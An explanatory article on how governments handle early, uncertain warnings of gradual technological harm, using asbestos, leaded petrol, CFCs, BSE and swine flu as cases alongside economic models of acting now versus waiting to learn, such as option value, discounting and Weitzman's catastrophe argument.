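# How governments respond to early, uncertain warnings of gradual technological harm

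## Gradual harm, early warnings and the ways governments can respond

Gradual harm is technological damage that builds up over years or decades without a single event that reveals it. Well-known cases include lead pollution from petrol, ozone depletion and climate change. Some researchers now warn of similar harms from advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of work. The first scientific reports usually come while the evidence is still weak. A government can respond by acting against the source, preparing society to live with the damage, ordering more research, or leaving things as they are. Any of these responses can be a serious mistake.

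### What makes a harm gradual

When a chemical works explodes, everyone knows about it the same day, and an inquiry can start the next morning. Gradual harms lack such a moment because, to differing degrees, they accumulate, appear after a delay and are difficult to reverse.

When harm accumulates, the damage depends on the stock that past use has built up, and only partly on current use. Suppose 100 units of a pollutant have collected in the environment and 2% of the stock decays each year. If all emissions stop today, 98 units remain after one year, about 82 after ten (100 × 0.98¹⁰), and about half after 34. If yearly damage is proportional to the stock, the damage still to come after a complete halt equals 49 years of damage at today's rate.

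The same arithmetic applies to delay. If emissions add 5 units a year and the government takes ten years to stop them, the stock climbs from 100 to about 127 units and then takes another twelve years to fall back. A ten-year delay therefore sets recovery back by 22 years. Even halving emissions would not stop the stock from growing at first, since 2.5 units would be added each year and only 2 would decay.

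Real stocks behave in roughly this way. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The 2022 scientific assessment, summarized on the website of the US agency NOAA, found that chlorine and bromine from those chemicals were still declining in the atmosphere. Borenstein (2023) reported in *UN says ozone layer slowly healing, hole to mend by 2066* that the hole over Antarctica needed about 43 more years to close, which would be nearly eighty years after the agreement. Carbon dioxide declines far more slowly. In the models that Science Feedback's *Cutting emissions today limits future climate impacts* draws on, 20 to 60% of the gas from burning fossil fuels stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

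Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its damage. Doctors gave the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol to pregnant women, and the injuries appeared in the next generation. The European Environment Agency's chapter *Twelve late lessons* lists several substances, among them asbestos, benzene and sulphur dioxide, whose quick and obvious effects came before the slow ones, sometimes by many decades. Such effects are not a reliable warning, because "mad cow disease" (BSE) and the ozone-destroying chemicals did not produce them. Latency also distorts the statistics, because illness counted this year reflects exposure long ago, and people exposed since then may still look healthy.

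Gradual harm can be hard to reverse for physical reasons, as with carbon dioxide, or for biological reasons, as with antibiotic-resistant bacteria and fish stocks that fail to recover from a crash. The reasons can also be social, when an economy has come to depend on the technology.

### Early warnings and what they leave open

An early warning is a scientifically plausible report of harm made before the evidence is conclusive. Some warnings rest on theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, years before anyone found the hole over Antarctica. Other warnings rest on experience with a related exposure. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in the United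 States in 1925 warned of likely damage to health.

An early warning of gradual harm can be uncertain about whether the harm is real, how large it is, and when it will come. It may offer strong evidence on one of these and almost none on the others. Physicians had recognised lead as a nerve poison since Roman times, so the open question in 1925 was how much harm the small amounts in exhaust would do. With CFCs, there was at first doubt even about whether the reaction happened in the real atmosphere.

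Governments may doubt whether a harm exists, how large it will be or when it will arrive, and each doubt affects a different decision. Doubt about whether the harm exists calls for testing how the technology would cause it, while doubt about its size affects how strict a rule should be. The timing determines how long a government has to decide. If serious damage is thirty years off and the remedy takes twenty years to work, the government has ten years to decide, even if it is still unsure about the harm's existence or size.

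The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of fourteen historical hazards, uses a related scheme. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, and under "ignorance", they do not know the outcomes either. CFCs before 1974 were a case of ignorance, because nobody had thought they might cause an ozone hole. An early warning moves a hazard from ignorance to uncertainty, so officials know more than they did, even though it feels to them like a new doubt.

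When little research has been done, officials can also mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The European Environment Agency calls Britain's handling of BSE a classic case. British veterinarians identified the disease in 1986, and the agriculture ministry's early position relied in part on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

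### The possible responses

Prevention means that a government acts on the source of the harm by banning, limiting or redesigning the technology. A familiar example is the phase-out of lead in petrol, which began in the 1970s. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the health evidence, found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen since 1976, closely tracking the use of lead in fuel.

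Adaptation means changes elsewhere in society that reduce the damage from a given amount of the technology. When the ozone layer thins, for example, sunscreen protects people's skin without removing the chlorine from the atmosphere. Prevention and adaptation are often needed together, because a ban reduces new additions but doesn't remove what has already built up. Even a perfect ban on CFCs would have left several decades in which people needed sunscreen. Adaptation also has drawbacks and limits.

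A government may also pay for research and wait for the results before acting, which is reasonable only if someone does the research. Between 1898 and the 1920s, British and other observers gave clear warnings about asbestos and recommended studies of deaths among workers. No systematic monitoring followed, although the methods of the day would have allowed it. In 1969 Britain's Swann Committee raised the concern that antibiotics in animal feed would breed resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow it up until the 1990s.

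Governments can use process rules to get evidence without imposing a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes these from substantive rules, which limit what a company may make, sell or do. Process rules govern how a company works, for instance by requiring it to test, document or report. In the paper's food example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. The label shows shoppers and researchers how much sugar is in a biscuit without limiting the amount.

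Casper and colleagues use this distinction to argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but counts in favour of a process rule, whose purpose is to produce evidence. Companies may not produce it on their own. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney may later read the memo to a jury.

Critics answer that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties prepare the way for bans. The size of the burden depends largely on the rule. Registering a product takes little work, but an independent safety assessment takes time and skilled people, and risk assessments are among the heavier items on the paper's own list. The second objection is not persuasive, because if the reports do lead to a ban, it will be because their contents convinced lawmakers.

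The remaining response is to do nothing, like a householder who leaves a slow leak in the roof because the ceiling still looks dry. Inaction is sometimes right, because the warning may be mistaken or the harm too small to justify a remedy.

Waiting, with or without research, is also a decision. While a government waits, exposure continues and the stock grows, as in the 22-year example. Companies build factories, workers train, and customers come to rely on the product. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and they can use formal models to weigh it against the losses from delay. But delaying regulation keeps only some choices open, and the option of acting at low cost tends to disappear.

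Waiting seldom feels like a choice to governments because the harm it causes is hard to see. According to the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short term, and it is clear who will bear them, while the harm from failing to act comes later and falls on people who cannot yet be identified. A minister who bans a chemical can therefore expect its manufacturer to object quickly.

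### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it does or will do harm and be able to change it, and that these two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

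Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in fuel. Seventy years later the effects were plain, but by then roads, suburbs, refineries and millions of jobs depended on the car as it was.

Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Some become more entrenched than others, and the signs he listed are long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. Expert opinion can become entrenched too. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. On their account, his findings entrenched a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, so expert knowledge, which was supposed to improve with time, was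 for a while an obstacle to change.

Harmful technologies can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the main objection, which is that the tension between knowledge and control is real but varies greatly in strength from one technology to another. A new engine may be novel in every part and still emit pollutants whose effects chemists already understand. Nuclear power and aviation are hard to analyse, but they involve a limited number of facilities or highly standardised designs, and competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. In such cases regulation often lags and then catches up, as it did when countries cleaned up car emissions after millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

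This is encouraging in general, but less so for gradual harm. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature, and gradual harms are typically hard to reverse. He also finds that nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists identified a new way that something apparently benign did damage. Smog, acid rain and ozone loss are examples. Many early warnings are reports of this kind, and they tend to arrive when the product is already in wide use.

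Since prediction fails, Collingridge argued, people should prefer technologies that stay correctable, so that they can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Many small power plants, for instance, are easier to correct than a few giant ones, though they lose some economies of scale. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee a technology's effects cannot tell how much correctability to pay for. He also points out that prediction is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the petrol car. He makes the more modest recommendation that at least some of the designs under development be easy to correct.

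Croy is right about the price, but people can often judge how hard a technology will be to undo before they know what harm it does. Enough was known at the outset about the persistence and spread of CFCs and of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, that anyone could have deduced that a problem, if one appeared, would take many years to go away. That was a reason to watch these substances more closely than ones that break down in a week, though it would not have justified a ban by itself.

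### False alarms and missed warnings

A government deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a mistaken warning that the government acts on, so the country gives up a useful product or pays for a substitute to avoid a harm that did not exist. A missed warning is a correct warning that the government does not act on in time. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" for these mistakes.

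For a given body of evidence, the less certainty a government requires before acting, the fewer harms it will miss and the more false alarms it will raise. Reducing both errors at once takes better evidence, which is a large part of the case for research and process rules.

Ordinary scientific practice guards more against false positives than against missed effects. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This threshold does nothing to ensure that a study is large enough to find a real effect. For example, a survey of a polluted river that was too small would still raise a false alarm at most once in 20 tries when nothing had changed, but it could miss seven in ten real increases. That balance may be sensible for a journal, since a false claim misleads other researchers, while a better study can still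 find an effect that was missed. A health ministry that uses the same threshold also adopts this balance between errors, often without having chosen it.

False alarms are also easier to trace than missed warnings, because each follows from a specific decision with a date and a cost. A missed warning may take decades to be discovered, by which time the officials responsible have retired. Successful prevention can be mistaken for a false alarm because the harm never occurs.

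## How often early warnings prove right, and how long action takes

The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* volumes, published in 2001 and 2013, are the fullest record of missed warnings. They are good evidence that governments can take decades to act on a warning that later proves right. But nearly all of their cases are hazards that turned out to be real, so readers can't reliably estimate from them how often warnings prove right.

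### How the agency chose and dated its cases

Most of the fourteen hazards in the first volume were already well known when the agency commissioned it. Specialists in each hazard answered four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what this cost or saved, and what lessons followed. The question about costs was the hardest, partly because most of the specialists had little training in economics.

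According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editor chose the second volume's topics with advice from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The authors had already studied their cases at length, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

Each author chose which report counted as the first credible warning, already knowing what harm had followed. A factory inspector's 1898 paragraph on asbestos stands out today because asbestos went on to kill so many people, but officials at the time read it alongside remarks on three other dusty trades. Hindsight therefore tends to give the first warning an earlier date, which makes the delay look longer.

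In the first volume, the gap between warning and effective action usually ran to years or decades, and in some cases to more than a century. Adequate information often existed, but decision-makers either did not receive it or discounted it. In the preface, the European Environment Agency treats a lack of political will as a more important factor than a lack of trusted information. The second volume adds many examples of companies that were slow to respond or obstructed action. It also contains five stories in which a quick response to a warning brought benefits, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk.

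The table gives the lag for six hazards.

| Hazard | First credible warning | First effective restriction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector's report | 1931, British dust rules; 1999, British ban | 33 years; 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, expert testimony in the United States | 1970s, start of the phase-out | About 50 years |
| PCBs | 1937, animal tests | 1970s, government controls | More than 30 years |
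| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1969, Britain's Swann Committee | 1997–1999, first EU bans | About 30 years |
| CFCs | 1974, theory of ozone loss | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
| BSE | 1986, discovery of the disease | 1988, British ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle | 2 years |

These lags depend heavily on which restriction counts as effective. The CFC lag would fall to four years if it ended with the 1978 US ban on most CFC spray cans. The antibiotics lag would also be shorter if it ended when Britain restricted a few antibiotics in feed, soon after the Swann Committee reported. The BSE lag would be longer if it ended in 1996, when Britain tightened its 1988 feed ban because infected material was still getting into cattle feed. Asbestos has two entries because the first rules did so little.

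### Asbestos

Companies began mining white asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories. In 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that had demonstrably injured workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged, glass-like particles. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their reports circulated among politicians and officials, who neither refuted them nor followed them up.

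In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. He said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were by then taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. Britain's Factory Department found too little evidence to justify further action in 1912 and again in 1917, but by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

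The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930. Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 of them and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, compared with 66% of those with twenty years or more. The true figures were probably higher, since the study excluded people who had already quit because of ill health. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out insulation workers and other users, who often breathed in more dust. Between 1931 and 1968 the authorities brought just two prosecutions.

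The evidence on cancer took longer to build up. Doctors reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany made the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. In Britain, the asbestos company Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. He found that those exposed for at least twenty years had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it.

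In 1960 Wagner and colleagues described 47 people in South Africa with mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer of the membrane around the lungs or the abdominal organs. They found that all but two had earlier been in contact with asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about forty years on average to appear. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

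Latency gave the industry's defenders an argument that was very hard to disprove. Dust levels had usually fallen since the sick workers started their jobs, so defenders could say that present conditions were safe. Checking this would take another 20 to 40 years, by which time dust levels would have fallen further and defenders could repeat the claim. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and Murray's remark in 1906 is an early example.

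Britain tightened its limits on asbestos dust in 1969 and several times in the 1980s. The EU banned five of the six types of asbestos in 1991, according to CORDIS, its research information service. The sixth, white asbestos (chrysotile), remained legal for many uses. France banned it in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and *Commission Directive 1999/77/EC* (1999) extended the ban to the whole EU from January 2005. Britain's exceptions included certain brake linings, some aircraft parts and the diaphragms used in existing chlorine plants, according to the law firm CMS (1999). Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost its appeal in 2001.

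The United States still permits some uses of asbestos in 2026. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a court struck down most of it in 1991. The agency later issued a rule banning chrysotile, the only type still imported. According to the EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), the rule stopped imports for chlorine production at once but gave the eight affected plants at least five years to convert, and up to twelve for a company with several plants. The rule does not cover other types of asbestos or asbestos already in buildings.

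In 2025 the EPA considered rewriting its chrysotile asbestos rule, then dropped the idea (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Chemical industry groups had argued in court that the rule went too far, while a union and several health organisations, including the Collegium Ramazzini, had argued that it did too little. On 19 November 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed every remaining challenge, holding that none of the challengers had established a right to sue (Judge Engelhardt, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). The rule therefore stands, but the court did not settle whether the EPA had exceeded its powers (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*).

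Banning asbestos does little for people who have already inhaled it. In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto forecast about 250,000 cases of mesothelioma in the EU over the following 35 years, and the disease normally kills within a year. Gee and Greenberg added lung cancer and asbestosis and estimated that 250,000 to 400,000 people were likely to die.

Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024, a quarter of a century after the country banned asbestos, according to the workplace regulator HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Deaths among men have started to fall, from an average of 2,091 a year in 2011–2020 to 1,771, but a decline among women may not be clear until the end of the 2020s. More than 70% of those who die are now over 75, according to HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Asbestos diseases together kill about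 5,000 people a year in Britain, according to HSE figures cited in the law firm Fieldings Porter's *HSE Publishes Asbestos-related Disease Statistics for 2025*. The EPA links more than 40,000 American deaths a year to asbestos.

Earlier action would have prevented many of these deaths. A Dutch study for Greenpeace, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace had a reason to favour a high estimate, but with a latency of forty years, a 28-year delay could plausibly account for more than half the toll.

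The 101 years in the table overstate how long Britain ignored the case for a ban. Deane's evidence justified controlling the dust and counting the deaths, and both were possible in her day. The case for a complete ban rests mainly on evidence of cancers, including some that follow brief exposure. Experts had accepted that evidence by 1964, and Britain took another 35 years to impose a ban.

### Warnings that proved false

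The first volume's editors also looked for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to send examples of precautionary action that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, reports a systematic search. It counts a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95% confidence.

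They collected 88 alleged false alarms from books, articles, websites and interviews. They compared each one with reviews by international scientific bodies or, where none existed, with national reviews and journal articles. Only four met the definition of a false alarm.

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
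| No regulator had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu |

Three of the four were US decisions in the 1970s: planting extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease that did far less damage than expected, vaccinating people against swine flu in 1976, and putting a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977. The fourth was US regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food.

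Swine flu was the most harmful of them. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as scientists knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer, but the committee never properly debated this. In March President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the entire population, at a cost of $135 million. Tests on six British volunteers and on monkeys suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead.

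About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials halted the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease had struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The flu never returned. Federal and state agencies spent about $125 million on the programme, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the government another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses.

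Even so, the decision was not obviously wrong when Ford made it. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only money, a $225 million programme is worthwhile if it has a 6% chance of averting another pandemic of that size. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time, though they think officials should have listened more to dissenters.

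### The dispute over false alarms

Critics of precaution, such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the risk analyst John Graham, argue that it leads governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks and to lose a technology's benefits, which can include better health. Graham, for example, blames precaution for halting nuclear construction in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and leaving the country dependent on fossil fuels.

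Hansen and Tickner reply that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not hold back precaution where it is warranted. They point out that companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants by late 1975, largely because money was short and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. They also suspect that many accusations of overregulation come from industries defending their products.

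The figure of four false alarms in 88 cases is less reassuring than it looks. Harmlessness is very hard to prove, and a case remains "unsettled" until somebody proves it. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise to 36. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out strict rules against small but real risks, which are a large part of what the critics object to. Some of the classifications are debatable too. The review lists BSE and its human form as unsettled, although the agency's first volume treats BSE as a clear case of a missed warning. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

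Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics, so the review measures how often the critics' accusations hold up. It does not measure what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken, because it would miss any false alarm that nobody wrote about.

Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms do less damage than missed warnings, because they affect fewer people and governments can correct them quickly. The swine flu alarm was quick to correct because the mistake was clear after one winter. But Congress did not remove the saccharin warning until 2000, 23 years after imposing it.

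American regulators gave no new approvals for irradiated food for well over a decade. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs, mainly because it kills the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner think better hygiene might have achieved the same benefits. If they are wrong, some people fell ill because of a false alarm and had no way of knowing that was the reason.

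### What share of warnings are right

To measure how often warnings prove right, a researcher would have to list them as they appeared, including those since forgotten, and follow up every one. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* comes closer to this than the agency's volumes do. Mazur judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as fluoridation, DDT and the contraceptive pill, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He wanted to find features visible at the outset, such as who raised the alarm and how the media covered it, that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Thirty-one cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

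The share of warnings that prove right can be low even when the science is good, because most suspected hazards may be harmless. Suppose researchers study 1,000 suspected hazards, of which 100 are real, using a method that flags 80% of the real hazards and 10% of the harmless ones. The method produces 80 correct warnings and, from the 900 harmless cases, 90 mistaken ones. About 47% of its warnings are therefore right, although it classifies 890 of the 1,000 cases correctly.

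Almost all the cases in the *Late lessons* volumes correspond to the 100 real hazards. A historian who studied only those hazards would find 80 warnings, all correct, and miss the 90 false ones.

A share *p* of the suspected hazards is real, and the method flags a share *s* of the real ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The proportion of warnings that are right is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This proportion depends strongly on *p*, the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 suspected hazards were real, 7% of the same method's warnings would be right. If 500 were real, 89% would be right.

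Nobody knows how often early warnings about new technologies prove right, but officials can often tell whether a particular warning is more likely than most to be right. Lead was a known nerve poison long before anyone added it to petrol, so a warning about leaded exhaust was much more likely to be right than one about a substance with no such history.

A second study also helps. If researchers test the 170 flagged hazards again with an independent method of the same accuracy, it will flag 64 of the 80 real ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so 88% of the warnings that pass both tests are right. But it will wrongly clear the other 16 real hazards. It also takes time. The delay is short if the harm shows up in mice within weeks, but Doll could measure the lung cancer risk in Rochdale only because some of the workers had been breathing asbestos for twenty years.

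## The choice between acting now and waiting to learn

Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if knowledge grows faster than the problem, a comparison the economist Thomas Schelling made for climate change in 1980. The better choice depends on how likely the harm is, what early and late remedies cost, how well they work, and when people learn whether the harm is real.

### A worked example

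Suppose a new technology will do $100 billion of harm if a warning about it is right, and none if the warning is wrong. The government can prevent all of the harm today for $20 billion. If it waits until research has settled the question, prevention will cost $40 billion and remove only half of the harm, because by then companies will have built factories and some damage will be under way. Adaptation at that point would cost $15 billion and remove 60% of the harm. If the research shows that the warning was wrong, a government that waited pays nothing.

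| Response | Cost if the harm is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at a 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then prevent | 40 + 50 = 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Wait, then adapt | 15 + 40 = 55 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Never respond | 100 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting and then adapting is cheapest. Using both late remedies would cost 55 and still leave 20 units of harm, so it is worse than adaptation alone.

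The choice depends on the probability of harm *p*, the cost of early prevention *K*, and the full cost *L* of a real harm after waiting, which includes both the remedy and the damage that remains. Acting now has the lower expected cost when *K* < *pL*, so the threshold probability is *K*/*L*. With *K* = 20 and *L* = 55, the threshold is about 36%. The government should therefore act now on a kind of warning that proves right 47% of the time, but wait if only 7% of such warnings prove right.

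The threshold also depends heavily on how well adaptation works. If adaptation removes only 20% of the harm, waiting and then adapting has an expected cost of 28.5 at *p* = 0.3, and acting now again has the lowest expected cost. Late prevention is then the better fallback, and the threshold falls to 20/90, or 22%. At *p* = 0.3, waiting is worthwhile only if adaptation removes at least 48% of the harm. An official who wants to wait is therefore relying on a forecast about adaptation as well as doubts about the harm.

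That forecast gets worse the longer it takes to learn the truth. In *The Greenhouse Effect*, the proceedings of a 1984 symposium, Abrahamson and Ciborowski (1988) pointed out that many measures for adapting to a warmer climate take a long time to put in place, so governments would also have to start on them fairly soon.

With research that settled the question today, the government would spend 20 if the harm was real and nothing otherwise, which would lower its expected cost from 16.5 to 6. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 10.5 for that research, more than half the cost of prevention.

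The example counts future and present costs equally. Economists usually discount future costs, which favours waiting. If the late costs fall twenty years from now, a discount rate of 2% a year shrinks the 55 to 37 and raises the threshold to 54%. Over longer periods, the choice of rate can determine whether to act now or wait. According to *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2% and only $2 at 4%.

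Nobody knows the right discount rate for a whole century, and Pindyck shows that this uncertainty favours early action. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, a $100 benefit a century from now is worth either $100 or almost nothing today, which averages about $50. A single rate of 0.7% would give the same value, well below the two rates' average of 5%.

### Option value and the two kinds of irreversibility

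Someone who ignored the possibility of learning would compare preventing the harm now, at 20, with never responding, at 30, and would act at once. Learning first and responding later lowers the expected cost to 16.5. Economists' standard account of this advantage comes from two 1974 articles, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both articles used this reasoning to argue for protecting nature.

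Suppose a developer wants to flood a valley for a reservoir worth 60. The untouched valley will be worth either 100 or 10 to later generations, with equal probability. Its average value is 55, so a simple comparison favours the reservoir. But a government that waits to learn the valley's value can keep it if it proves to be worth 100 and build the reservoir if it doesn't. The average result is then 80, the mean of 100 and 60. This is 20 more than the value of building now, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the average result by more than 20.

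This gain is the option value, which the OECD and many economists call "quasi-option value". It arises because a decision to leave the valley alone can be reversed later but flooding it can't, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Spending on protection can be irreversible too. A power company that installs a scrubber to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck describes this sunk spending as a reason to wait and lasting damage as a reason to act early.

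*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example of this conflict. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment is expected to do $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock decays annually. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy's expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should adopt it now.

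Waiting ten years is slightly better, by $87 million. It saves $1.330 billion on average, because the government keeps its money for ten years and then has only a 50% chance of needing to spend it. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion.

If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the extra pollution costs $1.492 billion, and acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. On the original numbers, acting now is better by about $30 million if the government could recover 80% of the $2 billion by reversing the policy after ten years.

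More uncertainty does not always favour caution. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the average at $20, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, and even the slower decay rate no longer reverses it. The government would adopt the policy after ten years if the damage was $40, just as it would at $30. The advantage grows because the government would have more to regret if it had spent $2 billion on a substance that proved harmless.

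Climate economists have applied such models to greenhouse gases. Several studies in Pindyck's 2006 review found that the money sunk in controls mattered more than the persistence of the gases, which implied that governments should start slowly. Those studies left out catastrophes. Models that included them favoured earlier and stricter action if the risk of catastrophe rose steeply with the amount of gas in the air. But their designers had mostly assumed the catastrophe rather than inferring it from evidence, and Pindyck concluded that research had not settled which policy was right.

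### When a small chance of catastrophe dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman made the strongest argument for including catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that a small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the analysis, including the discount rate.

His argument begins with how little people can learn about rare events. Past data show fairly well what usually happens, but they contain few or no extremes. An analyst must therefore estimate how widely outcomes vary, and allow for the true spread being larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

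An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, so it would be worth a great deal in a ruined world. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get larger, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar is then infinite, which implies that society should pay almost any price to protect the future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

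He did not take the infinity literally, and made it finite by limiting how bad extinction could be. In one of his examples, well-being is 1,001 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being is then 1,000 today, and the end of civilisation counts as zero. A 0.5% chance of that lowers expected well-being to 995, the same as living safely on one sixth of today's consumption, so people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If they valued survival a tenth as highly, the figure would be 33%. Neither valuation is obviously wrong, so the result depends on the value of survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

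For climate change, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. After adding the gases that thawing soils might release, he put the chance of warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He said he did not know how much extra caution the theorem justified, but he thought economists who ignored the small chance of extreme warming should have to explain why.

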